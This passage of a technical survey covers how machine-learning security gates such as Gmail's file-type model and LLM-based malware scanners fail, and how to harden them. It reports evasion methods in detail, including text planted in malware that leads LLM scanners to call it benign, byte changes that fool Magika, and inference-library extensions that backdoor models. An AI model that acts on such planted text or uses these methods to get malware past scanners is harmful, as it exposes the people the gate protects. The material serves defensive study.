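| The scanner stops | Detects it | Detect it | Detects it only if it also counts scores | Detects it only if missing answers count as disagreement |
| Every item gets the same default score | Misses it | Detect it | Detects it | Detects it |
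| The analyser for a rare file type breaks | Misses it | Detect it only with a file of that type | Probably misses it | May detect it when such a file arrives |
| The enforcement point ignores verdicts | Misses it | Detect it if the test follows the item to its destination | Misses it | Misses it |
| An attacker alters an item to fool the model | Misses it | Miss it | Probably misses it | Often detects it |

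### Letting the classifier abstain

Abstention works on individual items, whereas all these checks look for a fault in the gate as a whole. If there is reason to suspect that a verdict is wrong, the classifier gives no verdict and the item goes to another check or to a person, which makes the suspected error visible.

Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (2024), gave this name to a classifier combined with software that can withhold its answers. Ideally, the software would withhold every wrong answer and no right ones. The 2025 paper by Khokhar and colleagues, which has the same main title, extends the idea to nine designs. Their main tests used three ways of suspecting an error:

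- **Input checking.** A separate classifier decides whether the item looks unlike the training data.
- **Output checking.** The system withholds an answer if the main classifier's confidence is below a threshold, such as 80%.
- **A safety wrapper.** This combines the two checks and withholds the answer if either one fails.

One of their tests used records of network traffic, some normal and some from attacks. The researchers left three types of attack out of the training data, so the classifiers met them for the first time in the test, where unfamiliar attacks made up 20% of the records. The main classifier was a random forest, a group of decision trees whose answers the system combines. With a safety wrapper, the results per 10,000 records were roughly these:

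| | Classifier was right | Classifier was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer released | 7,520 | 250 | 7,770 |
| Answer withheld | 1,250 | 980 | 2,230 |
| Total | 8,770 | 1,230 | 10,000 |

The share of records released with a wrong answer fell from 12.3% to 2.5%, but the system left 22.3% of records undecided. It would have answered 56.1% of those correctly. At this rate, a gate that handles a million items a day would have to send 223,000 elsewhere, far too many for people to review. The 2024 paper had found a similar trade-off on the same data with a different input checker and confidence threshold. Errors fell from 12.33% to 2.25%, with 24.45% of records undecided.

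Results varied widely between datasets. On data from a metro train's control system, the safety wrapper cut the random forest's errors from 12.6% to almost zero, and 99.6% of the answers it withheld were wrong. Unfamiliar failures made up 12% of the test, close to the original error rate, so they probably caused most of the errors. The input checker recognised these failures very well. On a third dataset, of software errors, the wrapper cut the random forest's errors from 6.2% to 1.4%. It left 9.2% of items undecided, though the random forest had classified nearly half of those correctly.

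Confidence alone was often a poor guide. On the network data, a single decision tree always reported 100% confidence, so a confidence threshold never withheld its answers. With an 80% threshold, the random forest withheld only about 0.1% of its answers, and its error rate hardly changed. For logistic regression, the same threshold reduced errors from 24.5% to 1.7% but left 62.1% of records undecided.

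Zoppi and colleagues set each classifier's threshold to withhold about 15% of its answers on separate validation data. On the network test, this cut the random forest's errors from 12.3% to 3.9% and left only 9.7% of records undecided. About 87% of the withheld answers were wrong, a better result than the safety wrappers achieved. When they applied the same rule to XGBoost, another tree-based classifier, only 31% of the withheld answers were wrong. The threshold therefore has to be tested with the particular model and data.

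One way to reduce the number of undecided items is to pass them through a series of other classifiers until one is confident enough to answer. Khokhar and colleagues recommend starting with classifiers that make few errors, even if they abstain often. In one version, the last classifier was the decision tree, which never abstains. This left no items undecided, but the tree had no way to flag uncertain answers.

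A system that abstains needs a safe place to put undecided items. Khokhar and colleagues point out that a railway system can stop when an answer is missing, but an aircraft in flight cannot. For a mail gate, quarantine is often suitable. The number of abstentions also needs monitoring, because a sudden rise may mean that the traffic has changed, the model has broken, or an attacker is filling the review queue with unusual items.

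### When the monitor is wrong

A monitor can also fail by raising an alarm about a gate that is working. In 2026, the Windows Security app warned some users that Microsoft Defender Antivirus was switched off when it was running normally, according to TechRadar's *Windows 11's antivirus is repeatedly telling users that it's turned off*. SC Media's *Microsoft resolves incorrect Defender Antivirus alerts* reports that the fault appeared in test versions of Windows as early as June and affected both desktop and server systems. Microsoft acknowledged it in late August and released a fix on 17 September.

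Dismissing the warning was correct for this bug, but it is a risky habit for users to learn. Windows Central's *Is Microsoft Defender crashing on your PC?* reported that a bad update really did break Defender's scans on some computers. Someone who has dismissed several false warnings may dismiss a true one. An administrator who believes a false warning can also do damage, for example by replacing a working scanner or cutting a healthy server off from the network.

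Even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm the people who have to respond. Leong's score monitors raised false alarms on 2% to 10% of unchanged streams of 500 messages, depending on the classifier. At that rate, a gate that handles a million items a day would produce 40 to 200 false alarms daily. Raising the alarm limit would reduce that number, but the monitors would detect real changes more slowly or miss them.

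It is better for a sensitive monitor to trigger a second test than to shut down the gate. If the status display shows that a scanner is off, the system can send a few canary items through it. Correct verdicts on all of them suggest that the display is wrong, and an engineer can investigate without urgency. If any verdict is wrong, the system can alert someone at once and hold back irreversible actions. The alarm also needs regular tests. An operator can disable the scanner on a machine that handles no live traffic and check that the warning reaches the person on duty.

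## How can a harmful item avoid the classifier that would catch it?

A harmful file can get through a gate even when every component works as its developers intended. The classifier that would flag the file may never receive it, or may receive a description that the sender has influenced. In both cases, canary items still get the right verdicts.

### One file, two readings

A malware scanner rarely opens a file with the program the recipient will use. It has its own code for identifying the file's type and parsing it (breaking it into parts according to the rules of its format). If the recipient's software reads the file differently, the scanner examines something other than what the recipient will open. This difference is called a parsing gap.

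*Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit* (Jana and Shmatikov, 2012) describes two ways to get a malicious file past a malware detector. In a chameleon attack, the detector mistakes the file's type, and in a werewolf attack, it misreads the file's internal structure. Both attacks change only metadata, the parts of a file that describe its contents, and leave the malicious code unchanged.

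The researchers altered files containing five simple, well-known viruses and submitted them to 36 antivirus products through VirusTotal, a service that runs many scanners on the same file. They counted an attack as successful if a scanner caught the original file but missed the altered one, and at least one ordinary program still processed the altered file correctly. They found 45 such attacks, and every product was vulnerable to both kinds of attack. One attack worked on 35 of the 36 products, and two worked on only one each. Three attacks also got past the scanner that Gmail used at the time. Better knowledge of malware would not have helped, because the products already had the exact code of these viruses in their databases.

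Jana and Shmatikov doubted that a better parser could close the gap, even though each of these errors may be easy to fix. Format specifications leave details open, applications accept files that break the rules, and their behaviour changes between versions. A scanner would have to reproduce the quirks and bugs of every program on every computer it protects. A second scan on the recipient's computer can catch malware once it has been extracted from an archive, but it does not stop the attacks on executables and Office documents.

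In a widely reported case from 2026, a researcher published a ZIP file whose header falsely states that its contents are uncompressed. SC Media reported that only one of 51 scanners detected the malware inside. About a week after the disclosure, around 60 of 63 products still missed it, according to Malwarebytes' *Zombie ZIP method can fool antivirus during the first scan* (2026). The CERT Coordination Center, which handles reports of software vulnerabilities, issued a warning on 9 March and withdrew it on 24 March with its *Retraction of "Antivirus and Endpoint Detection and Response Archive Scanning Engines ..."* (2026). The case is not quite a new parsing gap, because standard tools such as 7-Zip cannot extract the file either. An attacker would also need to run a special program on the victim's computer.

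The file still exposes a weakness in the scanners. Cisco confirmed to CERT/CC that its ClamAV scanner cannot scan such a file. A gate should treat an archive it cannot read as having no verdict, because "no malware found" would be misleading.

### Sending a file to the wrong scanner

The Gmail study by Nasr and colleagues is a clearer recent example. Gmail first compares an attachment with signatures of known malware, then uses Magika to help choose a specialised scanner. An attacker who can get a PDF sent to the scanner for Windows programs does not have to fool the PDF scanner.

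The researchers assumed that the attacker had working malware that matched no known signature, and could change the file but not Gmail's software. Google had published Magika with its weights, and Gmail was running a version with the same weights at the time. An attacker could therefore run an exact copy of the model, calculate which bytes affected its answer most, and test changes without sending any messages through Gmail. If the weights had been secret, the attacker would have had to learn from Gmail's reactions or train a substitute.

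The first test used 1,130 files, ten for each type that Magika recognised, and did not require the altered files to still work. Changing five bytes made Magika misclassify about 90% of them. The 13-byte result described earlier comes from a second test, which allowed changes only in places that do not affect how a file works, such as comments. With more changes, Magika misclassified every file in that test.

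These percentages are for Magika alone. The researchers tested the whole of Gmail's scanner with one malicious PDF, chosen because popular antivirus scanners missed it. They altered it to mislead both Magika and older file-type tools, and removed the .pdf extension so that Gmail would use Magika. Gmail delivered the file to a second account they controlled. On Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, it opened in the PDF viewer because the operating system identifies file types differently from Gmail, a gap that Jana and Shmatikov had described 13 years earlier. On other systems, the recipient might have to restore the extension first. The attack is therefore possible, but a single delivery is too little evidence to estimate how often it would work.

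### What a secret key changed

The obvious repair is to give Gmail a private version of Magika. An attacker can then only train substitutes and hope that a file that fools them also fools the private model. Nasr and colleagues tried several versions of this idea:

- **Retraining with different random starting values.** An attacker with one substitute succeeded only 35% of the time with ten changed bytes, compared with about 90% when using the real weights. Looking for changes that fooled several substitutes at once recovered most of the lost success.
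- **Reading different parts of the file.** The private model took its bytes from secret positions. An attacker with enough substitutes, up to 4,096 in this test, still succeeded more than 90% of the time.
- **Adversarial training.** The developers added altered files to the training data. Training against ten-byte changes lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15-byte changes lowered it to below 90%. An attacker could get around the defence by changing more bytes than the training had covered.

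The most effective defence scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. It applies one round of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a common cipher, to each block of 16 bytes, and the developers train the model on the scrambled input. Changing one byte then alters several of the bytes the model receives, and an attacker cannot calculate how without the key. The model can still learn from the patterns that survive one round, but more rounds make it much less accurate. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file.

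The researchers tested this defence against an attacker with 512 substitute models, each trained with a different key. Even when changing 50 bytes, the attacker succeeded only 20% of the time. Google has deployed the defence in Gmail.

The rise from 13 bytes to 50 is a poor measure of the attacker's effort, because the changes don't have to escape human notice and most common binary formats have room for more than 1,000 of them in the first 2,048 bytes. The lower success rate matters more. An attacker with the published weights could check in advance that a file would fool Gmail, whereas now most attempts should reach the right scanner. But a 20% chance is still useful to someone who can try many times. The defence removes the advantage of having the public copy but leaves the model sensitive to small changes. The researchers acknowledge that it would fail against an attacker who could send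 enough test files, or who obtained the private weights and key.

### Scanners that read the sender's text

Some newer malware scanners use large language models. A whole program is usually too long for such a model, so conventional software first extracts evidence such as the file's metadata, the system functions it uses and any readable text. The model then classifies the file from this evidence, part of which the malware's author wrote. The author can add text that the program never uses, just for the model to read.

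In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) took existing malware and added a block of data that never runs. Text in the block falsely described the file as a legitimate security product and gave innocent reasons for the file's suspicious functions. Many of these functions, such as recording the screen, do occur in real security software. The researchers left the malicious code and the suspicious evidence in place.

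Gemini 2.5 Pro called 35 of 50 Windows malware samples malicious. After a change that included no instructions to the model, it called 30 of those 35 benign. When the researchers instead planted direct instructions to the model, it called none of the 35 benign. A filter that looks for instructions would therefore probably miss the more effective attack.

GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 called none of the 35 altered files benign. But GPT-5.5 Pro rated 25 of them as less than malicious and Claude Opus 4.7 rated 15 that way, usually as "suspicious". Some may have had that rating before the attack, because the researchers had selected the 35 samples by Gemini's original verdicts. A gate that blocks only files rated "malicious" would let the suspicious ones through.

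Gemini called 16 of the 40 altered Linux malware samples benign, and the other two models called none benign. Choi and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to a less convincing story, since many of these samples resembled malware for small connected devices, not security software. The alteration also made Microsoft's Windows Defender miss 10 of the 39 Windows samples it had previously detected. The added data changed file features that Defender uses for detection, even though Defender does not interpret the story.

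The sample sets were small, and each model judged each file only once. The results are strong evidence that the attack can work, but not a reliable estimate of how often it would work on other malware.

### More questions did not make the verdict safer

*ALIBI* tested models that write out their verdicts. A newer type, called a System One decision model, returns a probability for each permitted answer to a question. This suits a gate, because an operator can set a threshold on the probability. Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026), in *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, tested one such model, CLM-8B, on text descriptions of Windows programs. They compared four ways of getting a score:

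- **One question.** The model estimates the probability that the program is malware.
- **32 questions.** The model answers questions about specific behaviour, such as whether the program injects code into other programs. A separate classifier combines the answers.
- **Internal representation.** A separate classifier uses the list of numbers that the model computes from the description.
- **Combination.** A classifier uses the 32 answers together with the score from the internal representation.

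The researchers set each threshold so that at most 1% of harmless validation files were above it. In the main test, with 4,703 malicious and 6,126 harmless files, the actual false-positive rates were between 1.1% and 1.5%. A smaller test then added 14 different planted texts to the descriptions. Some were instructions, and others were claims that the file was harmless or invented evidence for such claims. The table gives the share of malware detected:

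| Method | Main test | Smaller test, no planted text | With planted text | With planted text and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 8.8% | 6.5% | 0% | Not reported |
| 32 questions | 57.9% | 59.5% | 1.5% | Not reported |
| Internal representation | 90.9% | 88.0% | 72.0% | 33.0% |
| Combination | 93.5% | 89.5% | 52.0% | 28.0% |

Splitting the verdict into 32 questions failed as a defence. The planted text moved only 11% of the individual answers towards "harmless", compared with 70.5% of the answers to the single question. But the classifier that combined the answers had learned from clean files, and the small shifts added up, so it missed almost every harmful file.

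The internal representation was the most robust, but it flagged 23.3% of harmless files that contained planted text, compared with 9.3% for the combination. Planted text can therefore also get a harmless file blocked.

The software that prepared the descriptions recognised all 14 planted texts and could add a line warning the model about them. Adding this warning reduced detection further, as the last column shows. In the development data, the same warning had appeared on 16.7% of harmless files but only 2.0% of malicious ones, so the classifiers treated it as a sign that a file was harmless. Basciano and colleagues conclude that such a warning should go to an analyst separately and be kept out of the text that the model reads.

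Even ordinary filler reduced detection. When the researchers lengthened the descriptions of 111 malicious files by 25% with harmless-looking function names and text, the combination's detection rate fell from 91.0% to 63.1%. They edited only the descriptions, not the programs, so some of these changes might be harder for an attacker to make in practice.

### Checking claims outside the model

Choi and colleagues also tried telling Gemini to be sceptical. They revised its instructions to say that the sender controls the text and metadata in a file, and that the model should verify any claim the file contains about itself. In a new run on the same 35 samples, Gemini called 29 of the altered files benign without the revised instructions and 15 (43%) with them, which is still too many for a gate to let through.

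The researchers suggest, but did not test, checking the claims with conventional software. Many programs carry a digital signature, which identifies the signer and reveals later changes to the file. If the text names a well-known company, the software can compare that name with the signature and label the claim "verified", "unverified" or "contradicted".

A signature check can establish who signed a program, but not whether the program is harmless. Much legitimate software has no signature, so a gate that blocked every unverified file would produce many false positives. A safer rule is never to count an unverified claim in a file's favour. Conventional code would have to enforce this rule, because telling the model to follow it would be another version of the sceptical instructions.

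The simplest way to keep the sender's text from influencing the verdict is to remove it before the model reads the evidence. An experiment by Basciano and colleagues suggests that this may reduce accuracy only slightly. They removed quoted text and section names from the descriptions of malware from a different source, then scored the files with the internal-representation method. The chance that a randomly chosen malicious file scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one fell from 94.7% to 94.1%. At the existing threshold, detection rose from 52.6% to 61.3%, but the false-positive rate also rose, from 1.2% to 2.6%, so the gate would need a new threshold. The experiment did not test removal as a defence, because the files contained no planted text and the researchers were checking whether the model had memorised known malware.

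### Scanning by more than one route

A file that misleads one scanner may not mislead another. In the Gmail test, the attacker had to get past Magika, the older file-type tools and a rule based on the file's name. A gate can therefore send a file to several specialised scanners when the tools disagree about its type, or when its name doesn't indicate one. The limit on work per sender matters here too, because attackers could overload the gate with ambiguous files.

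In the filler test, with 25% filler, at least one of two methods (the 32 questions and the internal representation) detected 62.2% of the malware, but only 29.7% was detected by both. A gate that blocks a file if either method flags it would catch more malware than one method alone, but it would also block every harmless file that either method wrongly flags. If each method wrongly flags 1% of harmless files, the gate would block up to 2% of them.

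Both methods used the same model and the same extracted evidence, so neither could find anything the parser had failed to extract. Using two methods therefore protects against a parsing gap only if they use different parsers.

### Separating the evidence from the verdict

In the scanners described so far, a model or a trained classifier turns the evidence into a verdict in a way that people cannot easily follow. Choi (2026), in *MARS*, who also led the *ALIBI* study, compared this with a more transparent approach. On the direct path, a language model reads the evidence and gives a verdict. On the separated path, it only lists claims about the file, each with a category and a severity from 1 to 5. A fixed formula then calculates the score:

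score = sum of (category weight × severity multiplier) over all claims

Suppose the model reports suspicious system functions at severity 4 and a network address at severity 2. With the weights in the study, these contribute 2.2 × 1.25 = 2.75 and 1.0 × 0.75 = 0.75, for a total of 3.5. The threshold for one of the models, GLM-5.2, was 3.025, so the gate would flag the file. If the model also reports a sign of harmlessness at severity 3, this contributes −1.5 × 1.0 = −1.5, so the total falls to 2.0 and the file would pass. An investigator could see which claim changed the verdict, but the formula gives that claim the same weight whether or not it came from planted text.

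Choi tested both paths on 1,195 Windows and Linux files with six language models. Both paths received identical evidence, and a verdict of either "suspicious" or "malicious" counted as flagging the file. The direct path was more accurate for all six models, by margins ranging from 3.7 percentage points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro (89.8% against 86.1%) to 20.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash (94.0% against 73.1%). However, with Gemma3-27B, which its provider withdrew before the main comparison, the separated path was 16.3 points more accurate, because direct classification raised many false alarms.

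The high accuracies are weak evidence that the models recognized what the programs do. A simple classifier that used only five properties, including file size and processor type, averaged 93.6% across harmless and malicious Windows files, compared with 92.4% for the direct path.

Separation did not make the verdicts more robust either. In a smaller test with three of the models, Choi removed the evidence fields that the system's fixed rules use as warning signs. The share of malware flagged fell by 29.2 percentage points on the separated path and by 10.0 on the direct path. Planted instructions had no clear average effect on either path, but the effect varied widely between models. On the separated path, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped flagging 28 of the 44 malicious files it had flagged before, whereas GLM-5.2 still flagged all 64 that it had flagged before.

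The advantage of the separated path is that people can inspect and revise its decisions. Choi recalculated all 9,456 stored verdicts from the saved claims and got the same results, even for two models that were no longer available. When he applied the system's normal formula, which also uses the models' confidence and some fixed rules, only 49.5% of the verdicts matched. An operator can therefore see how a new formula would change the verdicts before adopting it, without rerunning the models. But the study did not check whether the claims were true or helped analysts.

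These results favour taking a gate's verdict from the direct path and storing the evidence the model received. The operator could also collect claims and send the file to a person when the two paths disagree, though this would require a second model call. The claims would not explain the direct verdict, because the model did not use them to reach it.

Eleven of the malicious files got no usable verdict on either path from any of the six models. The software that collected the evidence limited the number of items but not their length, and some were millions of characters long. The evidence for these files ranged from 2.9 to 25.2 megabytes. If a gate fails open, malware could get through just by containing enough text. The collector therefore needs a limit on total size, and the enforcement point should hold any file whose evidence exceeds it.

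## How is the software around the model protected from tampering?

An intruder who can alter the gate's software or data can make a sound model useless for every file, for instance by giving it the wrong features or changing its answer afterwards, while an attacker who plants misleading text in a malicious file controls only that file. Anderson's first requirement, that nobody be able to tamper with the monitor, therefore applies to every program and file that affects the verdict.

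| What the intruder alters | Access needed | Visible symptom | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing code | A bug that a submitted file can trigger, or permission to change the program | Crashes, or none if the features are merely wrong | A parser with few permissions, and canary items of each file type |
| Inference library (the software that runs the model's calculations) | A package that the operator installs | Often none | A short list of approved extensions |
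| Model file | Write access to the model's storage | A changed file hash | A signature that the gate checks before loading |
| Threshold or allow-list (items exempt from scanning) | Write access to the settings | Fewer blocked items, though the scores look normal | Signed settings, and canary items that score near the threshold |
| Verdict message | Access to the channel between scanner and enforcement point | Two logs that disagree | A signed verdict tied to one item |
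| Retraining data | The ability to submit files to the training feed | Lower recall in the next version | A filter, and a test set closed to outsiders |
| Update server | Stolen credentials or a flaw in the server | Failed updates or unexpected files | A signing key kept away from the server |

### Code that reads hostile files

Preprocessing code is especially exposed because every sender can reach it. In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in open-source machine-learning software that a hostile input could exploit. They found seven bugs, of which six were exploitable. Three were in OpenCV, an image-processing library; two were in Malheur, which groups malware by behaviour; one was in Scikit-Learn, a machine-learning library; and one was in libarchive, which Malheur uses to unpack files. Two of the OpenCV bugs corrupted memory, and the third made the program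 miss a face in an image that still clearly showed one.

An input designed to fool a model usually affects only the verdict on that input. A memory bug can do wider damage, because one hostile file could overwrite the features of other people's files. Arithmetic faults can also spread. Programs use the value "not a number" for undefined results, such as the square root of a negative number, and later calculations with this value normally give "not a number" too. Comparing it with a threshold always gives "false", so a rule that blocks scores of 0.80 or more would let the item through. The gate should therefore check that a score is a valid number before comparing it with the threshold.

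Stevens and colleagues point out that these attacks often cause silent failures, with no effect except wrong answers. The bugs they describe are a decade old, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how many such bugs exist today.

*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 studies of models that run on phones and other devices. It reports an attack on preprocessing that succeeded on 81.56% of 320 apps. That figure does not apply to a mail filter on a guarded server, because the server is harder to reach than a phone app. An antivirus program on a customer's laptop is more comparable to the app.

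The review also found that research on defences and research on attacks focus on different threats. About half of the defences protect the model from theft, but only a quarter of the attack papers cover theft. About a third of the attack papers cover attacks that use misleading inputs, but none of the defence papers do.

### Extensions to the inference library

Inference libraries accept extensions from other companies so that models can run on many kinds of chip. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a malicious extension for ONNX Runtime, a widely used inference library. The extension needed only an ordinary user's permissions to read and change numbers inside the running model.

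During training, the extension could give a model a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the answer when an input contains a chosen mark. With just one poisoned training example, the backdoor worked more than 97% of the time on three sets of images. The backdoor becomes part of the trained model, so removing the extension does not repair the model. The researchers also altered the outputs of clean models already in use. Five malware scanners found nothing suspicious in the extension's files, because their public rules did not cover this kind of code.

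These were laboratory tests on image and language models, and the attacker would first have to get the operator to install the package. How much an extension can access depends on the library. Extensions had the most access during training in ONNX Runtime, whereas an extension to TensorRT, Nvidia's inference library, receives only the inputs it declares.

*Targeted Manipulation* (Luszczynski, 2025) includes sample malware that attacks a stock-price forecasting model from within its inference library. Small changes to the price data could double the slope of the forecast. A separate classifier meant to recognise altered data was right only 57% of the time.

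Rahaman and colleagues note that a digital signature does not cover what the code does when it runs, so signing the package would not stop this kind of attack. An operator can reduce the risk by allowing only a few reviewed extensions and by running the same canary items through a second inference library. A backdoor triggered by a secret mark would still pass the canary test, since no canary item would contain the mark.

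### Settings that change the verdict

An intruder who can edit the threshold doesn't need to alter the model. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95, for example, lets more harmful items through. Score monitoring doesn't reveal the change because every score stays the same. A canary item that scores 0.99 doesn't reveal it either, because it is still above the threshold, so the canary set needs some items that score just above the correct threshold. An allow-list needs a different test, in which the operator sends a harmful-looking canary item from an exempt sender or folder and then has to decide whether the exemption is still justified.

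Checking the settings file once a day may not be enough. Santharam, Kumar D and Somasundaram (2026), in *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise*, investigated an attack on a backup program that did not authenticate its configuration files. A tampered file led the program to install remote-access software. The attackers changed the file only in short bursts on isolated dates, then immediately restored the original. Someone who inspected it the next day would have found nothing wrong. If a gate records a hash of its settings with every verdict, an investigator can still find such a burst later. (A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. With a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.)

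### Training data from strangers

Malware changes quickly, so developers keep retraining their detectors on new files, many of which come from outside. Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, measured what happens when some of these files are malware labeled as harmless. They retrained a detector with lightly altered malware in one test and heavily altered malware in another:

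| | Before poisoning | Lightly altered malware | Heavily altered malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned share | 0% | 2.85% | 6.73% |
| Recall | 94.7% | 86.0% | 93.1% |
| False-positive rate | 3.2% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Threshold | 0.597 | 0.794 | 0.700 |
| Chance that a malicious file scores above a harmless one | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.2% |

The last row suggests that the detector still ranked files almost as well as before. The higher threshold may therefore have caused much of the lost recall, and a lower one might have recovered it. The false-positive rate also fell, so an operator who mainly tracked complaints about wrongly blocked files would have thought the new version was better. Before each release, both error rates need to be compared with the old version's, on a test set that outsiders cannot contribute to.

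The detector's performance stayed stable when the altered files were labeled correctly. An attacker therefore has to get the files both submitted and mislabeled. Mislabeling is easier to achieve if another classifier assigns the labels and no person checks them.

The researchers also tested a filter of three classifiers, each examining different features. It accepted a file for training only if all three agreed on its label. The filter removed 95.6% of the most heavily altered files, though the lightly altered ones had done more damage. It also rejected 15.5% of the clean data. By the study's estimate, 560,000 new malware samples are found each day. At that rejection rate, a company that received the same number of files would have to discard or review about 87,000 a day. The test was preliminary, with 12,500 files and a single round of poisoning.

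### The antivirus update that contained malware

An update server can deliver new programs, models and settings to every customer, so an intruder who gets into one may not need any of the other routes. Intruders gained access to a regional update server for eScan, an antivirus made by the Indian company MicroWorld Technologies, and placed a malicious file among the updates. According to The Hacker News (2026), the server distributed the file for about two hours on 20 January 2026.

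The file replaced a genuine eScan component that other parts of the program start automatically. Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack on eScan antivirus* (2026) describes its effects on the gate:

- **Allow-list.** The malware told eScan not to scan the Windows folder or the two main program folders.
- **Updates.** It prevented eScan from downloading new updates, including any automatic repair.
- **Status display.** It changed the recorded date of the last update, so that eScan looked up to date.
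- **Verdict channel.** Within its own process, it made the Windows interface for requesting malware scans return an error every time. A program that treats such an error as permission to continue fails open.

None of these changes required the intruders to defeat eScan's malware detection. On Kaspersky's test machine, eScan's self-protection blocked one of the changes meant to stop updates, but updating still failed. The error window displayed the message "The operation completed successfully".

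MicroWorld isolated the affected servers within an hour and took its whole update system offline for more than eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *eScan AV supply chain compromise*. Some customers then had to get the fix from the company and install it by hand because their copies of eScan could no longer update. Kaspersky's own monitoring found attempted infections on hundreds of machines, mostly in South Asia, but the total may be higher.

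Reports disagree about the digital signature on the malicious eScan update file. Infosecurity Magazine relayed a claim by the security company Morphisec that a stolen eScan certificate made the update look legitimate. Kaspersky called the signature fake and invalid. Xakep's *Антивирус eScan взломали, и он распространял вредоносные обновления* (2026), a Russian report, said that the file carried an eScan certificate but that Windows and VirusTotal rejected the signature. A strict check before installation would have stopped the file if the signature was invalid. If it was valid, eScan's maker, MicroWorld, had failed to protect its signing key.

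In a similar attack on 2 November 2026, an attacker used stolen credentials to upload fake updates for cPGuard, which scans web-hosting servers for malware. About 2,950 servers installed them in a little over 70 minutes (Zorz, 2026, *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers*). The updates ran as root, the Linux account with full control of a machine. They copied password hashes and login keys, and left a hidden way back in.

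OPSSHIELD's *cPGuard security advisory* (2026) says the company detected the attack within 12 hours. By then the updates had long since reached the servers. A corrective update removed the known files, but administrators still had to replace the passwords and keys that had been copied.

### Signed models and settings

ENISA (2026), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, sets out a defence against such attacks in draft guidance. A product should trust an update because of its signature, not because of the server it came from. The guidance covers models and configuration as well as programs. For a gate, the procedure could work like this:

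1. The developer lists the hashes of the model, the thresholds and the allow-list in one file, called a manifest, along with a version number and an expiry date.
2. The developer signs the manifest with a private key, on a machine separate from the update server. The gate already holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them.
3. The gate downloads the manifest and the files, then verifies the signature and every hash before it loads anything. This order is important because some model formats can run code while they load.
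4. The gate refuses a manifest that has expired or has a lower version number than the current one.
5. If any check fails, the gate keeps its old files and raises an alarm.

Putting the model and thresholds in the same manifest prevents an intruder from combining a genuine new model with a genuine but unsuitable old threshold. The version check is necessary because an old model's signature remains valid, so an intruder could otherwise reinstall a model with a known weakness. The expiry date exposes an intruder who keeps sending the gate an old manifest to hide a newer one. If the developer needs to return to an earlier model, they can list the old file in a new manifest with a higher version number.

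ENISA also suggests using different keys for different jobs, such as naming the latest version and authorising other keys. That way, a thief who steals one key does not necessarily control the whole update process. The system can require signatures from more than one person for the most sensitive changes.

Signing does not help if the developer signs a malicious file. In the SolarWinds attack, one of ENISA's examples, intruders inserted code into the company's software before it was signed, and customers received it as a valid update. Trend Micro describes an agent that verifies its software when it upgrades or adds a security module, and blocks the installation if the check fails. A check at installation does not detect later changes on the disk, so a gate should also check its files each time it starts.

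Strict signature checks can block legitimate updates. When the security company SecurityHive changed its root key, the key that authorises the others, some of its agents could not verify the new chain of signatures and stopped updating. Administrators had to delete the old signature data and restart the agents, or reinstall them. Refusing updates that could not be verified was correct, but it leaves a scanner increasingly out of date.

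### Separate accounts and protected processes

The program that opens suspicious files is the most likely to be taken over, so it should have few permissions. It needs to read a copy of each file and send a verdict, but not to delete files or edit the allow-list. The enforcement point, which never parses file contents, can run under a second account that has permission to delete. Model and settings updates should use a third account that neither program can access.

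An attacker who uses a memory bug to take control of the scorer can issue false verdicts, but cannot directly delete files or replace the model if the scorer lacks permission to do so. A separate program should hold the key for signing verdicts. The attacker could still have that program sign false verdicts while controlling the scorer, but could not copy the key and use it elsewhere later.

A program with administrator rights can normally stop an antivirus scanner or change its memory. Windows lets approved antivirus products run as protected processes, and the kernel then blocks such attempts by ordinary programs. This protection has to cover every component the scanner starts. In the eScan attack, the malware replaced one of these components.

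### Remote attestation

Remote attestation lets one machine check what software another machine has started. Before each program runs, the software that loads it records the program's hash in a security chip, and later programs cannot erase the record. To check a scorer, the enforcement point sends it a fresh random number. The chip returns the recorded hashes and that number, signed with a key that stays inside the chip. The enforcement point verifies the signature and compares the hashes with an approved list. It accepts the scorer's verdicts only if everything matches.

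The random number in an attestation report prevents an intruder from replaying a report made before the tampering. The record should include the inference library, its extensions, the model and the settings, because a report on the operating system alone would not reveal a malicious extension. Attestation does not establish that approved software is safe, because the hash of a malicious extension would still match if the operator had approved it.

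A matching report describes the software as it was when it loaded, so the recorded hashes stay the same if an attacker later exploits a memory bug. Some processors can also run a program in an isolated area that even the operating system is not supposed to read or change. Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that this makes attacks harder, but that many studies have found ways around it.

### A verdict that fits only one item

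Even with a trustworthy scorer, someone could alter its message on the way to the enforcement point or attach it to another file. Suppose the scorer approves an invoice at 14:03:00 and sends this message:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Allow |
| Item hash | 7c1e…90ab |
| Model version | 12 |
| Expiry time | 14:03:30 |
| Signature | Covers all the fields above |

The enforcement point verifies the signature, then checks that the message has not expired and that the model version is at least 12, the oldest version it currently accepts. Finally, it computes the hash of the file it is about to deliver and compares it with the hash in the message. If any check fails, the item has no usable verdict, and the enforcement point applies the rule for missing answers.

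| Attempted change | Result |
|---|---|
| Changing "block" to "allow" in another message | The signature no longer matches |
| Using the invoice's approval for a different file | The item hash does not match |
| Changing the invoice after inspection | The item hash does not match |
| Extending the expiry time | The signature no longer matches |
| Reusing the approval the next day, after the scanner has learned that the file is harmful | The message has expired |
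| Sending a fresh approval from model version 11 | The model version is too old |
| Reusing the approval for the same file at 14:03:20 | **The message passes** |
| Deleting the message | **The item has no verdict, so the outcome depends on whether the gate fails open** |
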